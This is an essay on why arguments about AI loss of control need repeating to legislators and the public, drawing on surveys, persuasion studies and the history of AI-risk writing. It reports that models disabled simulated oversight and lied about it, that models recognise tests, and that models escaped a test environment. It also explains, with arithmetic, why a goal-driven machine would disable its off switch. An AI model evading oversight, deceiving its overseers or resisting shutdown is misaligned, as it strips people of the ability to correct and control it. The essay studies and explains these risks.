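# Explaining AI Risk to Policymakers and the Public: Why the Arguments Need Repeating and What Has Been Tried

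## The argument and its audiences

Some AI researchers fear that advanced AI systems could escape human control, and that this could kill everyone. Computer scientists have voiced versions of this fear since at least 1951, when Alan Turing did. Explaining it to people outside the field is a separate task from establishing whether it is true, and researchers, campaign groups and a few company executives have tried to explain it for years with uneven success. In September 2026 Sam Silverman, an adviser on policy and communications, told the Wall Street Journal about the US Congress, "This is the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher." His comment appeared in *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, which the Hindustan Times reprinted. The researcher was Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning.

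The remark is wrong about Congress as an institution, though it may well be right about most of its members. In July 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI scientists, testified to a Senate subcommittee about loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), lists five senators as present.

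### The argument in six steps

Advocates word the argument in many ways. Most versions come down to something like this:

1. AI developers are trying to build systems more capable than people.
2. They train these systems on large amounts of data; they do not write them line by line, as engineers write ordinary software.
3. As a result, nobody can fully inspect the goals a system has ended up with, or fully specify the goals it ought to have.
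4. A system with the wrong goals may resist correction, because correction or shutdown would keep it from reaching them.
5. The more capable the system, the better its resistance works.
6. People could therefore lose control of it for good.

A *superintelligence* would be a system that greatly outperformed humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The list stops at loss of control because extinction is a further claim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science written for policymakers, notes that some experts take seriously outcomes as bad as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity, while others find them implausible. *Extinction risk* is the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. *Existential risk* also covers a future in which people survive but have permanently lost control.

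Russell told the senators that for most of the field's history, engineers understood how the systems they built worked internally. Over the last decade, he said, they have instead trained circuits with billions or trillions of adjustable parameters, which work well for reasons nobody can yet explain.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two experiments that illustrate how a trained system can pick up a goal nobody chose. In the first, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In the second, people gave feedback on a system's answers, and the system became better at convincing them it was right without being right more often. People who make the argument extrapolate from these small, harmless failures to far more capable systems.

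A system can reach almost any objective more easily if it keeps running and keeps its resources, so one that plans well enough would tend to resist being shut down or losing those resources, even if it is neither conscious nor malicious. Researchers call this tendency *instrumental convergence*. The campaign group ControlAI briefs British parliamentarians on AI risk. Leticia García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* lists the belief that a scheming system must be conscious or evil among the misconceptions that can derail these meetings.

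The six steps omit deployment. Somebody has to put the system where it can do damage, for example by giving it access to the internet or permission to run code and move money. The steps also don't address an objection from one parliamentarian, who told García Martínez's team that a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks, since that is what boards are for. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes other routes to the same outcome, in which people passively cede control, someone deliberately releases a highly autonomous system, or AI systems gradually accumulate economic, cultural and governmental influence. Refuting the claim about resistance does not rule out any of these routes.

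### What critics dispute

Few critics reject the whole chain of argument. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to break down the arguments about AI made by guests on Lex Fridman's technology podcast into their premises. They paired 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones and identified the premises on which each pair disagreed. Of these disagreements, 40% were about cause and effect, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values. The share about present facts was half of what one would expect from how often the guests stated facts. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of critics, and the analysis relied on language models. Human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them.

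This pattern fits the six steps fairly well. Critics mostly accept the description of how companies build AI today but dispute much of what is supposed to follow from it. Ten guests saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Others argued that AI would lack the drives that evolution gave animals, because people design it. Yann LeCun, one of the most prominent critics, argued that capabilities will arrive gradually, that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough, and that people will have AI assistants at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist on the other side, argued that people get no second chance with existential risks, so a history of recoverable failures is no guide. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its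 failures.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) also surveyed people who work in AI about several of the disputed claims. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at a large machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

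| Statement in Field's survey | Share agreeing | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics | Mean, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
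| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The groups gave similar answers about self-preservation but very different ones about the off switch. This suggests that safety researchers and their colleagues disagree less about whether an advanced system would resist people than about whether it would succeed. The evidence is limited, because safety researchers made up only about 9% of the sample. Their averages therefore come from ten people at most, most of whom came through one fellowship programme, to which Field also belonged. The answers also date from before February 2025, and opinions about how far away AGI is may have changed considerably since.

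Experiments bear more on the claim about resistance than on most of the others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which researchers gave models a goal and told them to reach it "at all costs". The models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. The weight such results deserve is disputed. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies on whether each measured what it set out to measure, covered the full scope of the behaviour, and would hold outside the laboratory. No study scored high on the last criterion. The two available studies of whether systems can copy themselves to new machines pointed in opposite directions. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the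 evidence points towards the risk but has serious gaps. They state that the phrase is not an estimate of probability.

Uuk, the lead author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, so the cautious verdict is hard to attribute to hostility. But even sympathetic experts read the evidence differently. Uuk and colleagues found that it leans slightly against situational awareness, which includes a system's ability to recognise that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that now regularly identify test prompts as tests. The studies that Uuk and colleagues graded also cover models only up to mid-2025, so they predate the episode in which OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code (The Straits Times, *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*,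 2026).

### Three audiences

AI researchers, legislators with their staff, and the general public need different parts of this argument, and advocates want different things from them.

Advocates mainly want AI researchers to believe that loss of control is a real technical problem and deserves some of the field's effort. Researchers already know how training works, but many are unfamiliar with the reasoning about AI systems' goals. In Field's survey, 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the term. (The paper's abstract says only 21% had heard of it, which is inconsistent with the paper's own table.) A third knew as little about the alignment problem, the general name for the difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such concepts, and Field concludes that communication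 should begin by teaching these concepts. That may be right, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so the correlation does not establish that reading causes the worry. A weak form of the belief is common, since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Advocates want a specific action from legislators, such as a signature, a hearing or support for a bill. Campaigners call this request the *ask*. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians she briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of chatbots such as ChatGPT. Members of the House of Commons typically have three to five staff, many of whom spend their time on constituency work, and some members of the House of Lords have none, so their offices rarely have anyone to look into the subject. Facts about training that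 researchers take for granted are new to this audience. Legislators also have to defend what they sign to colleagues, constituents and journalists, so they need an argument they can repeat in their own words.

A legislator can act without accepting all six steps. In September 2026, Senator Amy Klobuchar was drafting a bill on nuclear and biological threats that AI makes possible, and Senator Ted Cruz hoped for progress on it. A legislator could support that bill while believing that AI will only ever be a tool. A campaigner who worries mainly about loss of control may see the bill as either a partial success or a diversion.

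Members of the public can sign a petition or write to a representative, but their main influence is how highly they rank the issue. García Martínez reports that parliamentarians engage more readily with a subject when they see that it matters to their constituents, so she brings polls and recent press articles to her meetings. Parliamentarians often ask to keep the articles.

### Concern, salience, framing and rhetoric

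*Concern* is how worried people say they are when asked about an issue, and *salience* is how high they rank it among the problems that matter to them. A person can be very worried about AI when a pollster raises it but rarely think about it otherwise.

Support for a policy has the same limitation. In polling by ControlAI and YouGov, 79% of British respondents favoured a national AI regulator and 87% wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. But respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, and a legislator cannot tell from either figure whether any voter would put AI ahead of housing or hospitals. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal reported that people kept describing AI to him as "scary", and then remarked that nothing focuses the attention of Congress like an election.

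*Framing* means choosing which aspect of an issue to stress. In the debate over whether the US government should slow or restrain the development of the most powerful AI systems, Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" in their race to build self-improving systems. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, warned that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China". Both were talking about the same companies and technology, but Coxon stressed the danger of carrying on and Johnson the danger of stopping to regulate. A listener could accept every factual statement from both and still lean towards whichever danger came to mind first.

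President Trump framed the issue as Johnson did. When reporters asked him about extinction, he said it did not concern him, but that he was concerned about what would happen "if we don't win AI" (The Indian Express, *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction risk*, 2026). A poll that asked only how concerned people are about AI could place him and Coxon in the same category.

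*Rhetoric*, in its neutral sense, is the choice of words, evidence and speaker, which every explanation involves, honest or not. In her own briefings, García Martínez expects that if she opens with the bare claim that AI poses an extinction risk, she will hear "How so?", and a policy adviser from a campaign group has little standing to answer. So she opens with the 2023 statement in which Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of the leading AI companies called that risk a global priority, and hands over the list of names. The claim has hardly changed, but the *messenger*, the person or body that delivers the warning, is now somebody the listener has reason to take seriously. She is drawing on her experience of the meetings and did not test the two openings against each other. She also uses the list to gain time for an explanation, because talk of AI escaping containment sounds abrupt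 to people who do not yet know how developers make these systems. The number of unfamiliar steps between what such listeners already accept and the conclusion is called *inferential distance*.

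## Why one explanation is rarely enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on human reasoning and one of the earliest people to warn about AI, argued in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007) that people systematically underestimate inferential distance, and he offered an evolutionary reason. Hunter-gatherers lived in bands of at most 200 people and had no writing, so everyone in a band shared background knowledge. Someone who found a new oasis had to explain where it was, but not what an oasis was or why water was worth having. In that world, a person who made a claim with no obvious support was probably lying or foolish. Yudkowsky thinks people still react this way to conclusions whose support they cannot see.

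The evolutionary story is speculative, and Yudkowsky cites no experiment for it, but his practical advice does not depend on it. When an explanation fails, he wrote, the speaker has usually gone back only one step towards what the listener already knows, when two or more were needed. His example is a biologist who defends evolution as "the simplest explanation". This persuades a physicist, who has learned a history of science in which simple theories repeatedly won. Most other people find it mildly interesting at best. The biologist comes across to them as arrogant and takes them for idiots.

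The distance depends on who is talking to whom. *Inferential Distance*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum about human reasoning, gives the example of a physicist who has never heard of evolution but could easily follow the evidence for it. Similarly, a machine-learning researcher starts closer to the conclusion about AI than a member of parliament does. García Martínez advises other campaigners to replace terms such as "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking" with plain descriptions.

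Yudkowsky warns that speakers lose trust when they visibly give an argument more weight than the listener thinks it deserves. Someone who has thought about AI risk for ten years may find the point about shutdown decisive and show alarm, while a newcomer sees alarm over a point that sounds merely clever. He also warns that speakers have to fill in missing background without hinting that the listener lacks it, because that comes across as condescending.

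### The arithmetic of a six-step argument

Small losses at each step of an argument add up quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that a listener has an 85% chance of following each of the six steps, and that following one step does not affect the chance of following another. The chance of following all six is then 0.85^6, or about 38%, so most listeners would miss at least one step even though the speaker explained each one well. If a second explanation halved the chance of failure at each step, the chance of following the whole argument would rise to about 63%.

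| Number of explanations | Chance of following each step | Chance of following all six |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 38% |
| 2 | 92.5% | 63% |
| 3 | 96.25% | 80% |
| 4 | 98.1% | 89% |

The second explanation adds 25 percentage points and the fourth only about 10. The length of the argument also matters. If it had twelve steps instead of six, only 14% of listeners would follow everything the first time.

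Both assumptions favor the case for explaining again. Failures at different steps probably go together, since a bored or hurried listener will miss several. In the extreme case, where the same 15% of people miss every step, 85% follow the whole argument the first time, and a second explanation has far fewer people left to reach. The halving may not happen either, because repeating the same words to somebody who lacks a premise may change nothing.

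The losses may also be uneven. Suppose the listener has a 95% chance of following each of five steps but only a 50% chance of following the sixth. The overall chance is about 39%, almost the same as before. Halving the failure rate at all five easy steps would raise the overall chance to 44%, while halving it at the hard step alone would raise it to 58%. It is therefore better to find out where a listener got stuck before going over everything again. García Martínez recommends something like this from experience. When a parliamentarian says only "That won't happen", she asks questions until she finds the belief behind the remark, which a book or an open letter can't do.

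These figures are about following an argument, not accepting it. A listener may understand all six steps and still reject the fourth, perhaps rightly. A sceptic can also apply the same multiplication to whether the steps are true. Someone who thinks each step has an 85% chance of being true, independently of the others, should give all six together only a 38% chance, even after a flawless explanation. (This isn't the chance of losing control, which could also happen in ways that don't require all six steps.) Long arguments are both hard to explain and easy to get wrong, and a campaigner who notices only the first problem will be too confident.

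The idea of inferential distance is also easy to misuse. A campaigner can decide that anyone who remains unpersuaded must be missing some steps of the argument, and then no disagreement could ever count against it. This explanation is implausible for a critic such as LeCun, who knows how developers train these systems, but more plausible for the people in Field's survey who had never heard of instrumental convergence.

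### What one sentence leaves out

A speaker with an afternoon can explain every missing step to one listener, but has less room to do so with a large audience. *You Get About Five Words*, a 2019 LessWrong post, roughly estimates how much a message must shrink as more people need to act on it. Two colleagues who talk for three hours every working day exchange about 4.3 million words in a year. Ten people can perhaps all read the equivalent of four short books. A hundred people might all absorb several blog posts, a thousand might manage one, and larger groups can take in only about five words.

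The post warns at the top that all its numbers are made up or poorly sourced. A later comment on *You Have About Five Words*, the version on another forum, concedes that the original never really argued for the figure of five. A reader there objected that most people already know that large audiences need short messages, and that the post could leave them with a less accurate picture than they started with. The objection seems fair, since armies, churches and supermarket chains coordinate millions of people with instructions far longer than five words.

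But they do it by training people for weeks, employing supervisors and repeating the instructions. A campaigner who gets one newspaper headline or one minute of a legislator's attention can't do any of these things. The general direction of the claim is therefore hard to dispute when a campaigner reaches a large audience only once, even if no evidence supports the schedule itself.

Cutting the six-step argument to one sentence badly weakens it. García Martínez recommends the second slogan in the table below, and the other three are invented.

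| One-sentence version | Steps it keeps | Question it invites |
|---|---|---|
| "Companies are building machines smarter than us that nobody will be able to control." | 1 and 6 | Why will nobody be able to control them? |
| "AI is grown, not built." | 2 | Why is that dangerous? |
| "A machine with a goal won't let you switch it off." | 4 | Who would give it such a goal, and why couldn't we switch it off anyway? |
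| "AI could kill everyone." | None | How? |

The first version keeps the beginning and end of the argument but drops the steps that connect them. Listeners tend to fill the gap with what they already know, which for many people is a film about a robot that hates its makers. They may then reject the warning because they don't believe machines can hate, although that claim isn't part of the full argument. The third version is close to the real reasoning but can lead to the same mistake, because in ordinary speech things that have goals also have wishes. The last version states the further claim about extinction without giving a reason for it.

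Shortening the argument also changes what people argue about, because critics respond to the version they hear. They may soundly rebut "AI could kill everyone" without addressing the claim about loss of control. A defender who then brings up the missing steps will seem to have changed the subject.

As a partial remedy, one commenter under *You Get About Five Words* suggested writing long explanations in blocks, each with a short phrase that can stand in for it when there is no time for the rest. "AI is grown, not built" is one such phrase. It implies very little on its own, but a parliamentarian who has already heard García Martínez explain how developers train AI systems can use it to recall the explanation and pass it on. People who haven't heard the full explanation still need someone to give it to them.

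### How long one reading lasts

Even when a speaker has time for the whole argument and the listener accepts it, the effect may fade. Among the sources here, the best measurement of this for written political arguments is a US study, *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018). It tested five real opinion pieces on 3,571 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The pieces took libertarian positions on rail funding, climate change, a flat income tax, health care for veterans and Wall Street. Each participant read one piece, which took two to four minutes, or read nothing. Everyone then answered questions on all five subjects, and answered them again after 10 and 30 days without seeing the piece again.

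All five pieces shifted readers' opinions, by amounts ranging from 0.43 points on a seven-point scale for the climate piece to 0.92 for the one about Wall Street. Each piece had almost no effect on opinions about the other four subjects, so readers were apparently responding to the particular arguments. About half of the original effect remained after 10 days, and about half still remained after 30, which surprised Coppock and colleagues, who had expected a further decline. They suggest that an article brings certain considerations to the front of a reader's mind, where they soon fade, and also supplies information, which stays. They did not test this initial explanation separately.

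They repeated the experiment with people they called elites, including journalists, congressional staff, academics, lobbyists and financial professionals. They emailed about 32,500 of them, and 2,181 took part. They tested four of the five pieces on this group. The average effect was 0.28 standard deviations, against 0.52 among the Mechanical Turk workers, according to the *Errata* to the paper. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average.) For two of the four pieces, only some measures showed any change in elites' views. So people who work in policy can change their minds after one short article, but less readily than others. The elite participants answered a follow-up survey only at 10 days, so the plateau at 30 days applies only to the general sample.

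The findings call for caution. Two of the three researchers worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that also paid the participants and whose scholars had written four of the five pieces. However, the researchers registered most of their analysis in advance and had permission to publish whatever they found. About 31% of the Mechanical Turk participants had dropped out by the last survey. Participants also read what the survey gave them, whereas newspaper readers skip articles that look dull or disagreeable, so Coppock and colleagues say that their estimates may be an upper bound.

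The experiment still counts somewhat against the idea that people forget arguments almost at once. If half of an article's effect on opinions survives for a month, García Martínez's warning that a dense, technical briefing may persuade somebody in the moment and then "vanish" is too strong for opinions. People may still forget the reasons for their opinions. The experiment measured what people thought about taxes and trains, and did not ask them to repeat the argument that had persuaded them. A legislator who remembers being worried about AI but cannot remember why will struggle when a journalist asks, and will probably need the explanation again.

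Coppock and colleagues also estimate that only about 0.2% of American adults read even a very successful opinion piece, and this limited reach may matter more than the rate of decay. If the piece changed the minds of a tenth of those readers, national opinion would move by 0.02 percentage points, too little for any poll to detect. Much of the repetition that campaigners complain about is needed because most of the audience never saw the argument the first time, rather than because they forgot it.

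### When the other side answers

Nobody argued against the op-eds in the experiment, but warnings about AI rarely go unopposed. Several parliamentarians and their staff told García Martínez that technology companies often lobby them about the benefits of AI, and in Washington the warnings compete with concerns about losing a race to China.

In two experiments published in 2010 as *Dynamic Public Opinion*, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that most people who received competing messages days or weeks apart gave more weight to the most recent one, because the effect of the earlier message had faded. People who thought carefully about the first message held on to the opinion they had formed. Chong and Druckman's *Counter-Framing Effects* examines how the timing and repetition of a reply to an earlier frame affect its success. The results again depended on the audience,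 as people with a motive to form strong opinions from the first frame tend to defend those opinions against the reply.

Campaigners therefore can't use the same schedule for everyone. A listener who pays little attention will lean towards whatever he heard last, so campaigners need to repeat the warning after each rebuttal. With a listener who pays close attention, it is most important to get the first explanation right, because she will defend whatever she concludes from it. Campaigners sometimes arrive too late to give that first explanation. A senator whose first serious thought about AI concerned competition with China may already have formed a strong view, and he will hear the warning about loss of control as a rebuttal to it.

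These effects help warnings and reassurance alike. A company that tells legislators every month that AI will cure diseases benefits from recency as much as a campaign group does, and it can usually afford more meetings. When campaigners stop explaining, opinion still shifts, because the most recent arguments people hear come from someone else.

### Repetition and truth

Repetition can also raise belief without any explanation. In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) gave students 60 plausible statements about subjects such as politics, sport and the arts. Few students were likely to know whether the statements were true. In three sessions two weeks apart, they rated how certain they were that each statement was true or false. Some statements appeared in every session and others only once. Ratings rose only for the repeated statements.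 Psychologists now call this the *illusory truth effect*.

The effect appeared for false statements as well as true ones. So if people come to accept a warning about AI after hearing it many times, their acceptance is not evidence that the warning is correct. Critics of the warnings would be right to point this out. The same applies to persuasion by argument, since a skilful article can move people away from what most specialists believe as well as towards it. One op-ed that Coppock and colleagues tested defended climate sceptics, and it made readers less inclined to describe climate change as a crisis.

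The same point applies to the critics' slogans. "We can always switch it off" is short and plausible, and few listeners can check it, so repetition should make it more believable. If the public believes it after hearing it for years, that belief does not refute the arguments for AI risk.

The case for explaining AI risk again therefore has to rest on what the second explanation contains, not on whether it persuades. Repeating that AI may escape human control relies on familiarity. But if a listener thinks engineers write these systems line by line, correcting that gives them a checkable fact they lacked. An opinion poll may record the same change in both cases. One way to tell them apart is to ask people to explain the argument in their own words and name the step they find weakest. A sceptic who can do this has understood more than a supporter who can only repeat the conclusion, even though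 the campaign will count the supporter as its success.

The students in the 1977 experiment also had no stake in the answers. The second of the six steps, that developers train AI systems rather than write them, resembles the statements the students rated because it is factual, plausible and new to most people. The conclusion that people could permanently lose control of AI resembles those statements much less. Many listeners find it implausible from the start, and Hasher and colleagues limited their finding to plausible statements.

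Repetition has limits even where it works. John Cacioppo and Richard Petty, in *Effects of Message Repetition and Position on Cognitive Response, Recall, and Persuasion* (1979), had students listen to the same message one, three or five times in a row. Agreement rose with the first few hearings and then fell. They suggested that a second or third hearing helps people take in the arguments, but that people then grow bored and begin to look for objections. People rarely hear a recording five times in one sitting, though, and we can't work out from this study how many meetings in two years would be too many. New evidence or a new speaker would probably delay the boredom. García Martínez keeps about 80% of her pitch the same from meeting to meeting and varies the rest. She does this to find better arguments, but it may also help hold the attention of anyone who hears her twice.

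### How much of this applies to AI

None of the experiments in this section used a message about AI. The evidence on inferential distance that comes closest to AI risk is Field's correlation between familiarity and concern, and García Martínez's impressions from meetings, which had no comparison group. No experiment in any field supports the claim about compression, at least in the form of a schedule of word counts by audience size. The findings on decay, rival frames and repetition come from experiments on tax policy, election-style issues, trivia and university affairs.

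These findings may not fully apply to AI risk. Most people had some opinion about taxes before they read an article on the subject, whereas many have hardly thought about whether an AI system could resist shutdown. A first explanation could therefore be more effective, since there are fewer existing opinions to overcome. Its effect could also be less durable, because people easily change their minds about something they have barely considered. Events also matter more for AI than they did for rail funding during a quiet month of surveys, and one widely reported accident might change opinion more than several rounds of explanation. The argument's conclusion is also frightening, so people may avoid thinking about it, which they don't do with sport.

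A fairly cheap experiment could settle some of these questions. Researchers could give one group the six-step argument once, a second group the same text twice, two weeks apart, and a third group the argument and then a follow-up on whichever step each person had misunderstood. Half of each group would then read a good rebuttal. A month later, everyone would say how much they agreed with the argument and try to restate both sides. If the second group's views had shifted as much as the third's, but its members could not restate the argument, familiarity would explain most of their shift.

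Until somebody runs such a test, the timing of a survey deserves as much attention as its result. A survey taken right after people read a warning measures the effect near its peak. If the effect of AI warnings fades as fast as that of the op-eds, about half of the change will be gone ten days later, even if nobody has argued back.

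## Before 2023: long arguments for small audiences

Before 2023, most people who warned about advanced AI wrote long arguments for readers who already followed science or technology. This let them explain every step, but they reached few people.

### From Wiener to Joy

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted a wider audience than he got. In his 1956 autobiography, quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), he explains that he decided to move from "the greatest secrecy to a position of the greatest publicity" about the dangers of new technology. An essay he wrote for a newspaper in 1949 never ran, according to a New York Times article by John Markoff, excerpted on BeyondTHC.

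His best-known warning went to scientists instead. Wiener (1960) adapted a lecture into *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article for the journal *Science*. He argued against the idea that a machine must always stay under its makers' control. He thought most people believed that nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it, and that they therefore "pooh-poohed" the danger. His counterexample was checkers programs that learned from the record of their past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, they could beat the person who had programmed them, with tactics that person had not foreseen.

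Wiener also argued that people can't rely on switching a dangerous machine off, because they may realize too late that they need to. For example, an owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. People should therefore be sure, Wiener wrote, that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

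I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, was more hopeful. Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. His central argument was that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. He called this an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction. The passage, which Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* later described as memorable, takes up one paragraph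 of a long technical paper mostly about how brains work.

Overconfident forecasts made this harder to change. Darrach (1970) quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist within three to eight years and would reach genius level a few months later. Darrach believed him for a moment, then felt he had fallen for a clever piece of science fiction.

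Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reached many more people with an article in *Wired* magazine, *Why the future doesn't need us*. Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened humanity, mainly because their products could copy themselves and small groups could misuse them. He proposed that people stop developing the most dangerous technologies, which he called "relinquishment". Three months later Karin (2000), director of an American supercomputing partnership, wrote in a reply that the article was "getting a lot of buzz" and that Joy had appeared on CNN.

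People who already knew the subject were less impressed. Joy's friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Others said his worries were nothing new because experts had already written about them. "But does this mean it has reached people?" Joy asked.

### Essays and books

In the 2000s, Yudkowsky published several hundred essays online. Most were about how people reason, because he thought readers needed that background before they could judge the argument about AI. The essays attracted devoted readers, but only among people who could spend weeks on them. He had also co-founded a small research body, the Singularity Institute. In a summary of its views, the institute warned that AI systems might put scarce resources that people need to survive to other uses, and it dismissed the idea of a resentful "robot rebellion"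 as science fiction.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, brought the argument to a wider audience with *Superintelligence* (2014). The book compares humanity's future position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. It became a bestseller and prompted Elon Musk to call AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", according to The Economist's *Frankenstein's paperclips* (2016).

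In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell returned to Wiener's problem of wrong purposes and proposed a way round it. Engineers should build machines that are uncertain what people want, because such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose a robot's plan is equally likely to be worth 60 or −40 to its owner, so going ahead is worth 10 on average. If the robot lets the owner decide, the plan goes ahead only when it is worth 60, and the average rises to 30, assuming the owner judges correctly. A robot that is certain of its goal gains nothing by asking. Russell, who had co-written the standard AI textbook, gave other AI researchers a technical problem to work on as well as a reason to worry.

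| Author | First audience | What the author wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1960 | Scientists | Care over the purposes people give to fast machines |
| Good, 1965 | Computer and brain researchers | An ultraintelligent machine, soon |
| Joy, 2000 | Technology enthusiasts | An end to the most dangerous research |
| Yudkowsky, 2000s | Online readers | Research on giving AI safe goals |
| Bostrom, 2014 | General readers | A solution to the control problem before superintelligence arrives |
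| Russell, 2019 | General readers and AI researchers | Machines that are uncertain what people want |

Only Joy wanted people to stop doing something. Readers persuaded by any of the others might reasonably have decided to carefully build advanced AI themselves.

### What the paperclip maximiser was meant to show

The best-known thought experiment from this period comes from Bostrom's short 2003 philosophy paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The paper lists ways superintelligence would differ from other technologies, one of which is that it need not have humanlike motives. Its only goal could be something arbitrary, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, Bostrom imagines well-meaning programmers who build this machine by mistake, and it converts the Earth and then parts of space into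 paperclip factories.

The example illustrates two claims that Bostrom (2012) later named in *The Superintelligent Will*. According to the *orthogonality thesis*, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very clever machine would not automatically care about people. According to the other claim, *instrumental convergence*, even a paperclip machine would resist being switched off.

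Simple arithmetic illustrates the second claim. Suppose the machine would make a billion paperclips next year, but there is a 10% chance that its operators will switch it off before it starts. The switch then reduces its expected output by 100 million paperclips. If disabling the switch takes effort that could have made a thousand paperclips, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips will disable it. It would do this without any fear of death, and the same calculation applies if the goal is to make stamps or cure cancer.

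Setting a limit on a machine's goal might not stop it from using more resources. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered a machine told to make exactly one million paperclips. It could never be completely certain it had counted correctly, so it might keep using resources to check.

The assumption that the machine pursues one definite goal above everything else was more open to criticism. Bostrom acknowledged in 2003 that his reasoning about fixed goals need not apply to humans, who have competing desires and may have no top goal. The thought experiment can't show whether a trained AI system would be more like the maximiser or a person.

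Many listeners took the paperclip story as a forecast. Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, told The Economist that the scenario was "unrealistic", although he thought Bostrom was right to raise the question of AI motivation. But nobody had presented it as realistic. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build such a machine and paperclips carry no emotional weight. A machine told to win wars would have seemed more plausible, but readers would have blamed the danger on war.

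The paperclip example also had drawbacks. It was silly, which made it easy to remember but also easy to laugh at, and people who retold it in a sentence usually left out the reasoning. Many also took it as a story about a careless instruction, so better instructions seemed to be the remedy. Bostrom's 2003 wording is easy to read this way, but Yudkowsky later said he had meant a system that ends up with a worthless goal nobody gave it, which is closer to the third of the six steps.

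### Evil machines and conscious machines

Other listeners heard a claim that machines would become evil. The article in The Economist shows how easily this happened, even to a writer who understood the argument. The writer correctly explained that the paperclip story is about machines without human-like motives. Two paragraphs later, the writer reported that signatories of the 2015 open letter on AI wanted systems to be "robust and beneficial", and glossed this phrase as "do not turn evil".

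Consciousness caused a similar confusion. The same article quotes Francesca Rossi, who worked on AI ethics at IBM, as saying it was not realistic that machines would "one day wake up and change their minds about what they will do". Bostrom would have agreed, since his paper argues that a machine with a fixed goal is dangerous because it will *not* change its mind. In *The Economist's curious articles on artificial intelligence*, Chace criticised an earlier survey in the magazine for concluding that nobody need worry about superintelligence because today's computers have neither volition nor awareness. The confusion predated the paperclip example. Joy first became alarmed in 1998, when he heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil predict in a hotel bar that people would become robots or merge with them. The philosopher John Searle replied that this couldn't happen because robots couldn't be conscious.

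Some critics had understood the arguments. Some of the researchers in the 2016 article doubted that an intelligence explosion was likely, a direct reply to Good. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reported that many prominent researchers found Bostrom's views implausible or a distraction from nearer problems, at a time when AI systems could barely guide a robot through a door.

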